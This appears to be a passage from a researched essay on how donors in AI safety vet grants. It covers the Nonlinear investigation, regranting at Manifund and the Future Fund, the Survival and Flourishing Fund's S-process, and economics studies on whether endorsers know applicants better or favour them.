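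Another participant objected that an investor can lose only the money, whereas a bad grant can do damage. It could pay for someone who alienates the people he was meant to persuade, or who is careless with dangerous information. The man from Manifund answered by comparing two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 about nothing. Funding all 100 yields 1,000 − 400 = +600, so he thought light checking would do better than trying to pick the best ten. In the second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. Funding everything then yields 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000, so careful filtering matters a great deal.

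He thought that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often don't look impressive at first. His example was Manifold, an earlier venture of his, which looked doubtful when it applied for its first grant. Y Combinator turned it down, but another funder backed it. However, founders whose doubtful-looking projects failed are less likely to run a funding platform and tell their stories.

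Checking can still be worthwhile under the first set of numbers. Stopping every harmful project would gain 400 and stopping the great one would lose 1,000, so a check is worthwhile if it is more than two and a half times as likely to stop a harmful project as to stop the great one. A call that uncovers faked data might easily meet that standard, but a general feeling that an applicant seems odd probably would not. In the second set, even a check that could not tell good projects from harmful ones would help, because the average project does harm.

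The sums also leave out the good that the money could have done elsewhere. If that is 10 units per project, funding all 100 gives up 1,000 units to gain 600. And the sums assume that the donor sees every project. Suppose a better-informed funder has already chosen from the set, with an even chance of having taken the great project, and has left all four harmful ones. A newcomer who funds everything that remains can expect 500 − 400 = +100, before subtracting the good that the money could have done elsewhere. So the case for light checking is strongest for a funder who sees projects first, and weakest for the newcomers whom the fund manager was trying to warn.

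### Turning a rumour into evidence

The best-documented attempt to check a rumour in this community began with a reference check. In early 2023 Ben Pace was deciding who could use the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people in AI safety and effective altruism. Two of the founders of Nonlinear, a small organisation that incubated projects in the same field, asked to visit for a week. Nonlinear had received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund the year before. Pace (2023) recalls in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* that the referees one founder listed were positive or strongly positive. But someone not on the list told him of former employees who felt the organisation had taken advantage of them and who feared retaliation if they came forward.

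Pace let the founders visit and told one of them that the report troubled him. He thought a rule that banned people over vague anonymous accusations would be too easy to abuse. On the first day of the visit, a second person warned him about the experiences of two employees. Both warnings appear to have originated with the same two employees, so they were weaker evidence than two independent warnings. Pace drafted a short notice for the office's message channel, but the second person asked him not to post it because the former employees might suffer for it.

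Pace decided to investigate for himself. In his post, he estimated that this took 100 to 200 hours, and *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023) revised that to about 320 hours over six months. He interviewed 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, read messages and bank records, and spoke to the two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. One person who had worked for a founder told him to be suspicious of any reference from someone who had never been below that founder in power. Pace promised to pay Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money after publication, for their time and courage.

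Pace concluded that the two had horrendous experiences while living and travelling with the founders, and that two of the founders bore much of the responsibility. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, he was 90% confident that both had taken risks they strongly regretted, come away worse off and needed months to recover, and 85% confident that they had good reason to fear retaliation to a degree unknown elsewhere in the field. He also told readers that he had searched for negative information. A long search like that would turn up complaints about many organisations, so readers had to ask whether these were worse than they would have expected.

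Nonlinear replied in December 2023 with a rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages. It pointed out that the complaints came from 2 of its 21 employees and called many of them false or misleading. The main disagreements were these:

| Subject | Allegations reported by Pace | Reply from Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Tiny pay of $1,000 a month, with living costs covered | The $1,000 came on top of travel, rent and food, in a package worth about $70,000 that Chloe had accepted |
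| Contract | No legal employment | A written work contract and recordings of the job interviews exist |
| Isolation | The founders refused requests to live apart and discouraged time with family and partners | Alice lived apart for two of her four months, and Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five |
| Illness | Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice when she had covid | The founders fetched food, and there was vegan food in the house |
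| Drugs | A founder asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | The request was for legal medicine from a pharmacy |
| Threats | A founder's messages read as a veiled threat to Alice's career | The founder warned that she would give her own side if Alice kept spreading falsehoods |

Both sides agreed on the $1,000 a month and the shared household. They also agreed that Chloe had driven in Puerto Rico for a month or two without a licence, though Nonlinear thought the legal risk was small. Nonlinear's contract and payment records weaken the impression that Chloe did not know what she would earn. It is less clear which drugs were requested. Before publication, one founder approved Pace's summary of Nonlinear's position, which described a request for recreational drugs as well as productivity drugs, but the December reply mentioned only legal medicine. Whether a message was a threat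 or a fair warning depends partly on whether Alice had been telling the truth, which was the main dispute.

The two sides also disagreed about Pace's methods. He presented his concerns to the founders in a three-hour call shortly before publication. They asked for a week to gather evidence against them, and he refused. They then threatened to sue for libel if he published without waiting. A friend of the community who saw a draft found errors, and Pace corrected some of them. But two hours before publication, he and his colleagues decided it was too late to deal with another error.

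An outsider who reviewed the affair that December argued that Pace had spent months hearing about events at which only five people were present, and had avoided three of those people. The reviewer and one of Pace's colleagues put a hypothetical version of the case to three journalists, two of whom were the reviewer's employers. One would have delayed publication, another thought the decision depended on whether the group could quickly produce its evidence, and the third was wary of promising sources a date. Pace's colleague replied that the reviewer's standard would have made it impossible to publish anything, and pointed to the sources' fear of retaliation. That fear was a good reason to protect the sources, but a week's delay to look at contracts and messages would probably have made the post more accurate. Pace expected that he had got some details wrong, and wrote in *Closing Notes on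 Nonlinear Investigation* that the truth could be better or worse for Nonlinear than he had made it look.

Very few grants could justify an investigation like this. Pace estimated that about $800,000 a year would make it worthwhile for someone at Lightcone to do such work full-time. At 2,000 hours a year that is $400 an hour, so his 320 hours would cost $128,000, about twice the average grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's report of May 2021. A commenter who listed each side's mistakes in *Places I think people messed up and where improvement is needed* guessed that the community had spent 1,000 to 10,000 hours or more on the affair. As a cheaper check, Pace suggested that anyone who had funded Nonlinear could ask for receipts.

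### Who holds the warnings

The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose job includes hearing such complaints, receives about 20 a year. Pace compared it to an institutionalised whisper network that collects sensitive information but can rarely act on it. Four of his interviewees spoke to him only on condition that he kept what they said from the team, and some expected sharing it to hurt their chances of funding.

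A manager on the team, replying under *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, agreed that it was not a police force and did not see its mission as pursuing justice. But she denied that it rarely used what it knew, saying that it regularly advised people on their decisions. The team sometimes cannot act because the person complaining will not let it ask the other side for their account, and it seldom publishes findings because doing so takes time. Confidentiality also keeps it from correcting public claims it believes are wrong.

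Private advice of this kind can protect the funders who receive it, but it does nothing for donors outside the network and can harm the accused. Before Pace published, some organisations had begun to keep Nonlinear away from events because of complaints it had had little chance to answer. By contrast, private warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded AI safety before his fraud came to light, did too little to stop people relying on him.

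*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a new platform's plan to publicly list donation opportunities in AI safety, together with their references and endorsements. The organisers have set aside $100,000 of the round for the best commenters to give away. That gives people a reason to write useful comments, which would save each new donor from asking the same questions. But people who will speak only in confidence are unlikely to post warnings there, so a donor who finds several endorsements and no criticism should still ring a former colleague.

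## Giving trusted people a budget of their own

A donor who trusts someone's judgement can give that person money to grant to others instead of asking for advice. This is called regranting. An endorser can vouch for any number of projects, but a regrantor has to choose between them, because spending half of a $100,000 budget on one project leaves only half for all the others. She may still spend the donor's money more freely than she would her own savings.

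The largest trial of regranting took place in 2022 at the Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It began in February with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. The fund set aside over $100 million for them, in budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened their recommendations, usually within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had made none. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as an open call for applications. Most of the grants went to projects the fund would not otherwise have known about. Once aware of the projects, however, it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of all the grants,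 by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. So only about $6 million depended on trusting the regrantors' judgement, and their main contribution was to find projects. The fund planned a systematic review for October, and FTX collapsed in November.

### How Manifund's programme works

Manifund, where a team member argued for light checking, copied the model in 2023. It started with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Most of the money came from one anonymous donor. In the 2025 programme, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

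Manifund's staff choose the regrantors, though a large donor can nominate someone or add to a particular person's budget. For 2025, Manifund looked for regrantors with good taste in people and projects, about five hours a month to spend on the work, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders cover badly (Manifund, 2025). It mostly avoided existing grantmakers, but in 2026 it is also inviting some from Coefficient and Longview, reasoning that even professionals come across grants too small or too strange for their employers.

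A regrantor may find a project through work or friends, or pick one from the proposals on Manifund's website. She decides how much to give and publishes her reasons. Manifund then checks that the project is eligible and sends the money, sometimes within a week of the recommendation. Political campaigns and lobbying are generally ineligible. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to its regrantors most of the time. It sets a stricter standard for projects in which the regrantor is involved, and generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries. The donors who supplied the budget have no veto. Manifund asks the larger donors to add 5% for its running costs.

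Nobody at Manifund has to decide whether a project is good, so a donor's due diligence consists almost entirely of choosing a regrantor or trusting Manifund to choose one.

Manifund's public record of the grants, *Where regrantors give*, lists 146 between April 2025 and June 2026, averaging about $14,000. Some were tiny, such as $502 to help a researcher from China attend a conference, but more than half the money went to eight projects. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to the research group Forethought, and four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure. Manifund had advised regrantors that the large funders probably already knew about any organisation that had raised over $1 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone in 2025 alone. The regrantors answered that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders.

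Regrantors' published reasons show that they also rely on people they trust. Thomas Larsen, a researcher who put $40,000 into a theoretical project, had asked several people he trusted about it and heard only praise. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it. A donor who gives Becker a budget is relying on those colleagues too, even without having heard of them. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, paid $60,000 towards a fellowship for bloggers partly because he thought other funders had overlooked it, so he was not worried about adverse selection. A donor outside the field would have found that hard to judge.

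Manifund (2026) wants at least $2 million for 2026, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each and more to those who use it well. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. Manifund's separate wish list, *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), names 34 people, many of whom had not yet agreed. Four of the 34 are founders whose own projects received early money from Manifund's regrantors. Only one is listed under people with unusual networks, a group Manifund says it needs more of.

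The 2026 programme is also open to donors who want to choose grants themselves. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* invites anyone with at least $50,000 to donate to become a regrantor with their own money. The platform handles only the contracts, payments and legal arrangements for funding individuals. Manifund particularly wants employees of AI companies, who often had good judgement but until recently could not sell their shares.

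### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's main evidence that regranting works is a single project. In August 2023 four regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for six months of research into how the internal structure of neural networks forms during training. The project grew into a nonprofit called Timaeus, which later received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient.

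Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up:

- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all its donors.
- Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
- $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
- At 53 times its original value, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors have given to all projects.

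The reasoning is that if investors had bought the same percentage of the organisation in 2023 and in 2026, they would have paid 53 times as much in 2026. Manifund acknowledges that it assumes this percentage stays the same from year to year.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) confirms the $160 million grant and calls it Coefficient's largest in AI safety. But it describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and does not mention Timaeus. Manifund says about half the founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, so it considers 20% a conservative estimate of Timaeus's share of the credit. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14%, the first grant is no longer worth more than the cost of the whole programme.

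Some of the money is also uncertain. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Counting only the base grant cuts the multiple from 53 to 36 and the value of the $143,000 to about $5.15 million, just under the $5.2 million.

The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised more money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its donors bought no shares, so any percentage is a guess, but if donors had bought 20% of the organisation in each of those years, the 2023 donors' stake would have shrunk to 80% of its original size in 2024, 64% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. That alone would reduce the $7.6 million to $3.9 million.

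A bigger problem is that the calculation measures money raised rather than good done. Investors buy shares in a company because they expect profits, but Coefficient's $160 million is a cost, and Resolution has yet to show what it can do with the money. The grant shows that the field's largest funder thinks very highly of the team, but Coefficient could be wrong.

It also came at the end of a chain of endorsements. Evan Hubinger, the main backer in 2023, had mentored Hoogland at the training programme MATS. After he funded the project and endorsed it publicly, two of the other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money on the strength of that. Kidd runs MATS, and Weinberg was Manifund's founding engineer. Hoogland is fairly sure that the public support from Manifund's regrantors then helped him win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. At least two of the six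 favourable opinions, from four regrantors and two large funders, therefore drew on an earlier one. Coefficient's opinion probably owes less to Hubinger's, because by 2026 it had three years of Timaeus's research to examine.

The regrantors' credit also depends on what would have happened without the regrant. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed Timaeus for Manifund before the merger. He thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that the early money helped it start several months sooner and with more security. The regrantors provided 24% of the money Timaeus raised in 2023. If Richardson is right, they deserve credit for the earlier start, which may have been valuable, but not for 24% of everything Timaeus became.

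The same calculation makes every early donor look good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 in the autumn of 2023. At 53 times its value, that grant would be worth $24 million, more than the $21.3 million total that the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists for its whole round in the second half of that year. Both funders backed the same project, so the calculation cannot show that regranting finds better projects than other methods.

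Manifund was raising money for its next programme when it published these figures. It chose its list of successes in hindsight, partly by having the AI model Claude rank past grants. Comparing one grant with the whole budget partly addresses this concern, because the comparison would hold even if every other grant had achieved nothing. However, Manifund's regrantors have backed about 200 projects, one of which was bound to attract more money than the rest, and Manifund made the comparison after it knew which one.

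Some of the smaller successes are more persuasive, though no one can calculate a multiple for them. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying the inside of AI models. Use by researchers is better evidence of value than a grant from another funder. In October 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by the philosopher Rob Long, who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI company officially commissioned. Apollo Research, also on the list, is a weaker case because it received its $335,000 from regrantors only after raising $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

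### Regrants that Manifund thought a poor fit

Richardson also discussed three grants that he thought were a poor use of the programme, though he had only recently joined Manifund and said he had low confidence in his views.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former regrantor, gave $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a new test of AI abilities. The details were confidential, so other funders could not learn from the grant. Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson feared that such tests help companies build more capable models. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication started by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Donors who want to support his own work can give to the Center directly, so a donor who gives him a budget probably hopes he will find other people's work to fund. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group. Richardson thought its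 leaders might be too inexperienced for how fast it was growing.

Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old, and said an earlier grant of his would be a better example because it was similar and had been around longer to prove itself. That grant paid for a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, which Manifund now counts among its successes. Gleave also defended his grant, pointing out that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups in the EU with any traction and could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

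These three grants total $550,000, about a tenth of everything Manifund's regrantors have given. Austin Chen of Manifund noticed that they tended to be large grants to established organisations, each made by one very busy person. He stressed that the grants might still be good, and that Manifund's complaint was that other funders could have made them. The review therefore gives little evidence of how often regrantors back projects that fail, which a donor would also want to know.

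Chen also described a problem with the grants that turned out well. Several regrantors thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but each waited for someone else to fund them, which he called a game of chicken. Waiting undermines regranting's main selling point, speed, and the large funders are getting faster too. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's $160 million took six weeks.

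### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individual evaluators, called recommenders, direct money, but they decide in the same round and software combines their choices. The fund calls this method the S-process, short for simulation process. The money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

An application first goes to speculators, who are trusted people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Each has a budget and can make a speculation grant straight away. The grant can also qualify the application for the main round. In 2024 an application needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to be sure of consideration.

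The fund then invites recommenders (twelve in both 2024 and 2025). They read the applications, interview some applicants and meet three or four times for three hours each. For each project, a recommender draws a value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The first $50,000 might pay for a researcher the project badly needs, and the next $50,000 for a nicer office. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much he wants to defer to each, and these curves determine how much money each recommender directs.

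Finally, the software takes the recommenders in turn until the money runs out. On each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 goes to the project where, according to her curves, the next dollar is worth most, given what the project has already received from everyone. The fund subtracts any speculation grant from the final figure, and Tallinn can still adjust the amounts.

Suppose Ana and Ben have $100,000 each and take turns giving $1,000, and three projects have asked for $100,000 each. Ana values every dollar for project A at 10 points, for C at 8 and for B at 2. Ben values every dollar for B at 10, for C at 8 and for A at 2. Ana gives her first $1,000 to A and Ben gives his to B. Their values stay the same, so they do the same on every later turn. After 100 turns each, A and B are fully funded and C has nothing, even though C has the highest average score, at 8 points against 6 for each of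 the others.

This happens because the curves are flat. Suppose instead that the value of an additional dollar to each project falls steadily to zero as the project's funding approaches $100,000. Once A has $20,000, its next dollar is worth 8 points to Ana, the same as the first dollar for C. She then splits her money between A and C, and Ben does the same with B and C. The round ends with about $69,000 each for A and B and $62,000 for C. The funding for a project that every recommender likes but none ranks first therefore depends on how quickly they think their favourites will run out of good uses for money.

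The fund intends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2025 the company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the decision. The software also includes an imaginary recommender, whose curves are the average of everyone's, to give some weight to broad support. In the example with flat curves, this recommender would spend its first $100,000 on C. In the 2025 round it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI.

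One person's enthusiasm is enough to fund a project under either system. But Manifund publishes who made each grant and why, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables list only how much came from each group of recommenders, some of whom are anonymous. A donor who wants to follow one of the fund's recommendations may not be able to find out whom to ask about it.

### Speculators and their refilled budgets

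Speculators have more power than their small grants suggest, because an applicant whom no speculator supports will rarely be considered. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. A recommender can add an application without one to the round, but seldom does. The 95% figure is not an acceptance rate, since it excludes applications that nobody evaluated.

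The process gives speculators a reason to choose carefully, because if the recommenders later rate a project highly, the speculator who backed it gets the money back, or more, to spend on other projects. The two groups can disagree sharply. In the 2024 round, a laboratory at the Australian National University had received $480,000 in speculation grants, but Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the recommenders would have given it $32,000. The laboratory was entitled to the larger amount, so any penalty fell on the speculators' future budgets.

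Refilling budgets in this way gives speculators feedback within months, whereas with most vouching in AI safety nobody finds out for years whether the endorser was right. But the feedback only measures how well speculators predicted the recommenders' opinions, so a speculator who shares the recommenders' blind spots will see her budget grow. The Future Fund similarly based part of its regrantors' pay on whether it later funded the projects they had discovered. Manifund's calculation for Timaeus also scores regrantors highest for backing what Coefficient will like, although one reason to have regrantors is to find good projects that Coefficient would miss.

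### What a recommender has time for

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says that when he first served as a recommender, in 2021, there was more money than he and his colleagues could find good uses for. By 2024, he says, the number of applications had more than doubled and their quality had improved. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) reports that he had well over 100 applications to evaluate, with about $1 million depending on his decisions. Even four meetings spent entirely on individual applications would have given the recommenders less than seven minutes for each.

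He read most applications once, looked at a few of the attached documents, decided that the project was unlikely to reach his standard and moved on. For others, he emailed people who knew the applicants and phoned some of the applicants, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. He was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or a major accomplishment or excellent work that he could verify. He knew that this favoured insiders and tried to correct for it, but doubted that he had done enough.

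His account supports the idea that vouches matter most when time is short. But an applicant without friends in the field could also impress him quickly with finished work, if he was able to judge it. A new project led by someone he had never heard of had neither vouches nor finished work to recommend it.

Applicants had also learned how to appeal to recommenders. In 2021 Mowshowitz pointed out publicly that the process rewarded asking for a lot of money. At the time, recommenders had to describe the value of funding each project with a simple curve, which by default fell in a straight line from the first useful dollar to the last. If a project asked for $100,000, the value of an additional dollar had halved by the time it had $50,000. If it asked for $500,000, an additional dollar at that point was still worth 90% as much as the first, so the larger request made it easier to get the first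 $50,000. By 2024 recommenders could draw the curve in several pieces, and could give a high value to the first $100,000 and none to anything beyond it.

He had also noted that it helped applicants to tell a clear story connecting them to credible people. Three years later he saw many applications that stressed such connections and asked for far more than the organisation had ever spent. He responded to the large requests by favouring modest ones, but connections are harder to correct for. If applicants collect them because they know recommenders look for them, more bad projects will have them, and a well-known name on an application will be weaker evidence that the project is good.

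Mowshowitz served again in 2025 and found even more strong applications, many from organisations that were outgrowing what the round could give them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a total of $34.3 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Mowshowitz was one of three recommenders in a group that gave special attention to projects about freedom. The fund had expected that group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $14 million. A group of three recommenders who concentrated on fairness had the same expected budget and directed $1.8 million. The funder therefore has influence beyond choosing the recommenders, because how far he defers to each of them can change the amount they direct several times over.

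The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The main round again has places for twelve recommenders, although the people change from round to round, and the fund planned to announce their decisions in September. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with results due by the end of November. These have recommenders with relevant expertise, but every round uses the same speculators, so a climate scientist who applies must first persuade someone from the pool that Tallinn and his advisers chose.

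## Whether people judge those they know better or favour them

Endorsers in AI safety often know applicants as friends or colleagues. They have seen more of the applicant's work than a stranger has, which should improve their advice, but the advice is likely to suffer if they also want the applicant to get the money. Nobody has run a controlled study of AI safety giving to find out which effect is larger. The best evidence comes from economists' studies of small businesses in India, medical research in the United States, bank loans in Germany, and investors in shares and start-ups.

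### How to tell knowledge from favour

Grantmakers might fund their friends more often than strangers because they know their friends' work better or because they like them, and the funding pattern alone doesn't show which. *Rent Seeking in Elite Networks* (Haselmann, Schoenherr and Vig, 2018) describes an example from Italy, where two economists found that banks lent more to firms with which they had social ties. They concluded that the ties made it easier for firms to borrow, but they had no data on the terms of the loans, so the banks could equally have been doing favours.

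We can find out by comparing how the projects that grantmakers fund turn out. Friends' funded projects should do better than strangers' if knowing the applicant helps grantmakers judge the project, and worse if it leads them to favour the applicant.

Suppose again that one project in ten is good, and that an endorser vouches for 60% of strangers' good projects and 10% of their bad ones. As before, 40% of the projects she vouches for are good. Her record with friends could differ in several ways:

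- She knows their work better. She vouches for 80% of their good projects and 5% of their bad ones, so 64% of the projects she vouches for are good.
- She favours them. She vouches for 80% of their good projects and 30% of their bad ones, so only 23% are good.
- She does both. She vouches for 90% of their good projects and 15% of their bad ones, so 40% are good.

If she both judges her friends' projects more accurately and favours them, the friends' projects she backs succeed exactly as often as the strangers' projects she backs. A donor who looked only at those projects would conclude that friendship made no difference. But her knowledge widens the gap between how often she vouches for good projects and how often she vouches for bad ones, from 50 percentage points to 75. Favour raises both rates equally, so it doesn't change the gap. To measure the gap, a researcher also needs to know how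 good the projects she didn't back were, which is difficult because many of them never go ahead.

Able people tend to befriend other able people. If an endorser's friends were better researchers to begin with, their projects would do better even if she chose among them at random. A convincing study therefore needs something that separates friendship from ability, such as a lottery or an accident of timing.

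### What neighbours know, and what they report

The strongest evidence that people know useful things about their acquaintances comes from *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022), a study in the Indian city of Amravati. The researchers put 1,345 owners of tiny businesses, such as tailors and grocers, into groups of about five neighbours. Each owner ranked the group's members by how much extra profit they expected each to make from a $100 grant, which was more than the average owner's monthly profit. The owners answered behind screens so they could not copy one another.

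The researchers then gave grants by lottery to about a third of the owners and tracked everyone's profits over the following months. They could then compare highly ranked owners who won with highly ranked owners who lost, so it did not matter if these owners had better businesses to begin with.

On average, a grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of the grant's value. For the third of owners whom their neighbours had ranked highest, the increase was between 24% and 30%. For the rest, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Giving the grants only to the highest-ranked owners would have roughly tripled the return.

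Hussam and colleagues also found that each additional neighbour's opinion improved the forecast, up to the four available for most owners, with no sign that later opinions added less. The neighbours agreed completely about an owner in fewer than 15% of cases, so they were not just repeating a shared reputation. Adding the owner's ranking of herself did not improve the forecast. Owners also seemed to know whom to ask, since the people they named as best informed gave rankings about 40% more accurate than average, though this could have been chance.

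Owners reported their own profits, which is a possible flaw. If boastful people impressed their neighbours and then exaggerated to the researchers, the neighbours would look better informed than they were. The lottery removes most of this problem because it spread boastful people evenly between winners and losers. The problem would remain if boastful people exaggerated more as their profits grew, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for the owners' earlier profits and income.

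The neighbours had no reason to lie when they ranked one another's prospects, because they had not yet heard that rankings could affect who got money. They then answered questions about one another's profits, income and assets. In half the groups, the researchers said that whoever came top would get extra lottery tickets. The correlation between the answers and the truth was 30% to 34% lower in those groups. People tended to move their relatives and close friends up the rankings. Some may have wanted to help their poorer neighbours, but that would not explain why they favoured friends and family.

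Favouritism that causes a loss of a third could change a donor's decision. For the careful endorser in the earlier example, the correlation between her vouches and the quality of the projects falls by a third, from 0.42 to 0.28, if she vouches for 20% of bad projects instead of 10%. That halves her likelihood ratio from 6 to 3 and lowers the chance that a project she vouches for is good from 40% to 25%. Her vouch is then no longer enough for a donor who needs better than a one-in-three chance. The comparison is rough, because ranking neighbours by income is not the same as vouching for a project.

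The researchers also paid some groups for honesty. Their formula scored each person's answers against other people's, so nobody had to know the truth. They told the owners only that honest answers would earn them an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. When grants were at stake and the answers were private, the payments more than doubled the accuracy of what people reported about their neighbours, although the estimate is imprecise. The payments made no difference to what people reported about themselves. Having people reveal their answers to the group improved accuracy only when no grants were at stake.

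In a policy brief on small firms in Ghana, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) call finding people who would make good use of support a central challenge for governments. A donor might do just as well by collecting facts about the applicants as by asking people who know them. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the Indian analysis and confirmed its main results, but found a coding error in the part that compared the neighbours' rankings with facts such as education, age and business assets.

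The original paper reported that the third of owners who looked best on these facts gained 14% of the grant's value in extra household income each month, compared with 30% for the third whom their neighbours ranked highest. With the error corrected, the figure for the facts works out at 40%, so they predicted income better than the neighbours did. Using both the facts and the rankings raises it to 47%. For profits, adding the rankings raises the figure from 26% to 38%. The neighbours therefore knew something the facts left out. Masetto and Ubfal also found that the rankings separated the best owners from the middling more clearly among men than among women.

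AI safety donors could not copy the method based on facts, because the researchers learned which facts mattered by giving out hundreds of grants at random and tracking the results, and nobody has done this with research grants. Donors also can't count on endorsers being as well informed as these neighbours, who visited one another about 22 times a month. A tailor can see whether the shop next door is busy, but even a close colleague of a safety researcher can't see whether the research is making a catastrophe less likely. Endorsers in AI safety also nearly always know that money is at stake, so the less accurate answers neighbours gave when they knew this are the better guide to what a donor will hear.

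### When closeness means working on the same subject

Committees of working scientists decide which medical research the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds. Their task is closer to AI safety grantmaking, because they have to judge research before anyone knows what it will achieve. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) examined whether these scientists judged work close to their own more accurately or just more favourably.

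For a 2013 draft, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, though, so applicants with many close reviewers might simply be better scientists.

To get around this, she used the difference between the committees' permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in when needed. They are similarly qualified, but the permanent members have more influence. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by three reviewers at a meeting. Two of the first applicant's three are permanent members, but only one of the second applicant's is. The two applicants should be about equally good, so if the first does better, the likely reason is that the reviewers close to that applicant had more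 influence.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists who apply for these large grants have often nearly finished the research, and publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards, and used citations to those papers as a measure of the applications' quality. This let her compare how the committees treated good and bad applications from scientists close to them and from other scientists.

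The reviewers were both biased and better informed. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a modest improvement in the application would have. But committees also told good applications from bad ones better when a permanent member knew the area. The correlation between their judgments and the quality of the applications was more than 50% higher. If the committees had treated these applicants like any others, they would have removed the bias but also lost the knowledge, and the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%.

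That is a small advantage, and the published paper says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. Citations are an imperfect measure, since fashionable work can attract more of them than it deserves. The estimate also leaves out people put off applying by favouritism. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li gives the example of a student at a rural institution who sees a clubby field and decides not to enter it.

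Scientists cite many people they have never met, so being close in this sense is not the same as being friends. Closeness to the subject can even make reviewers harsher. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a leading research university, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals. Those whose expertise was closest to a proposal gave it lower scores, a result that *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) also describes.

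Experts may be harsher because they notice more flaws. If NIH reviewers favoured their own fields just to bring those fields more money, one might expect these evaluators to have done the same. Perhaps reviewers are generous only when they know whose work they are reading. But the two settings differ in other ways, and a small grant round at one university may give evaluators little reason to promote their field.

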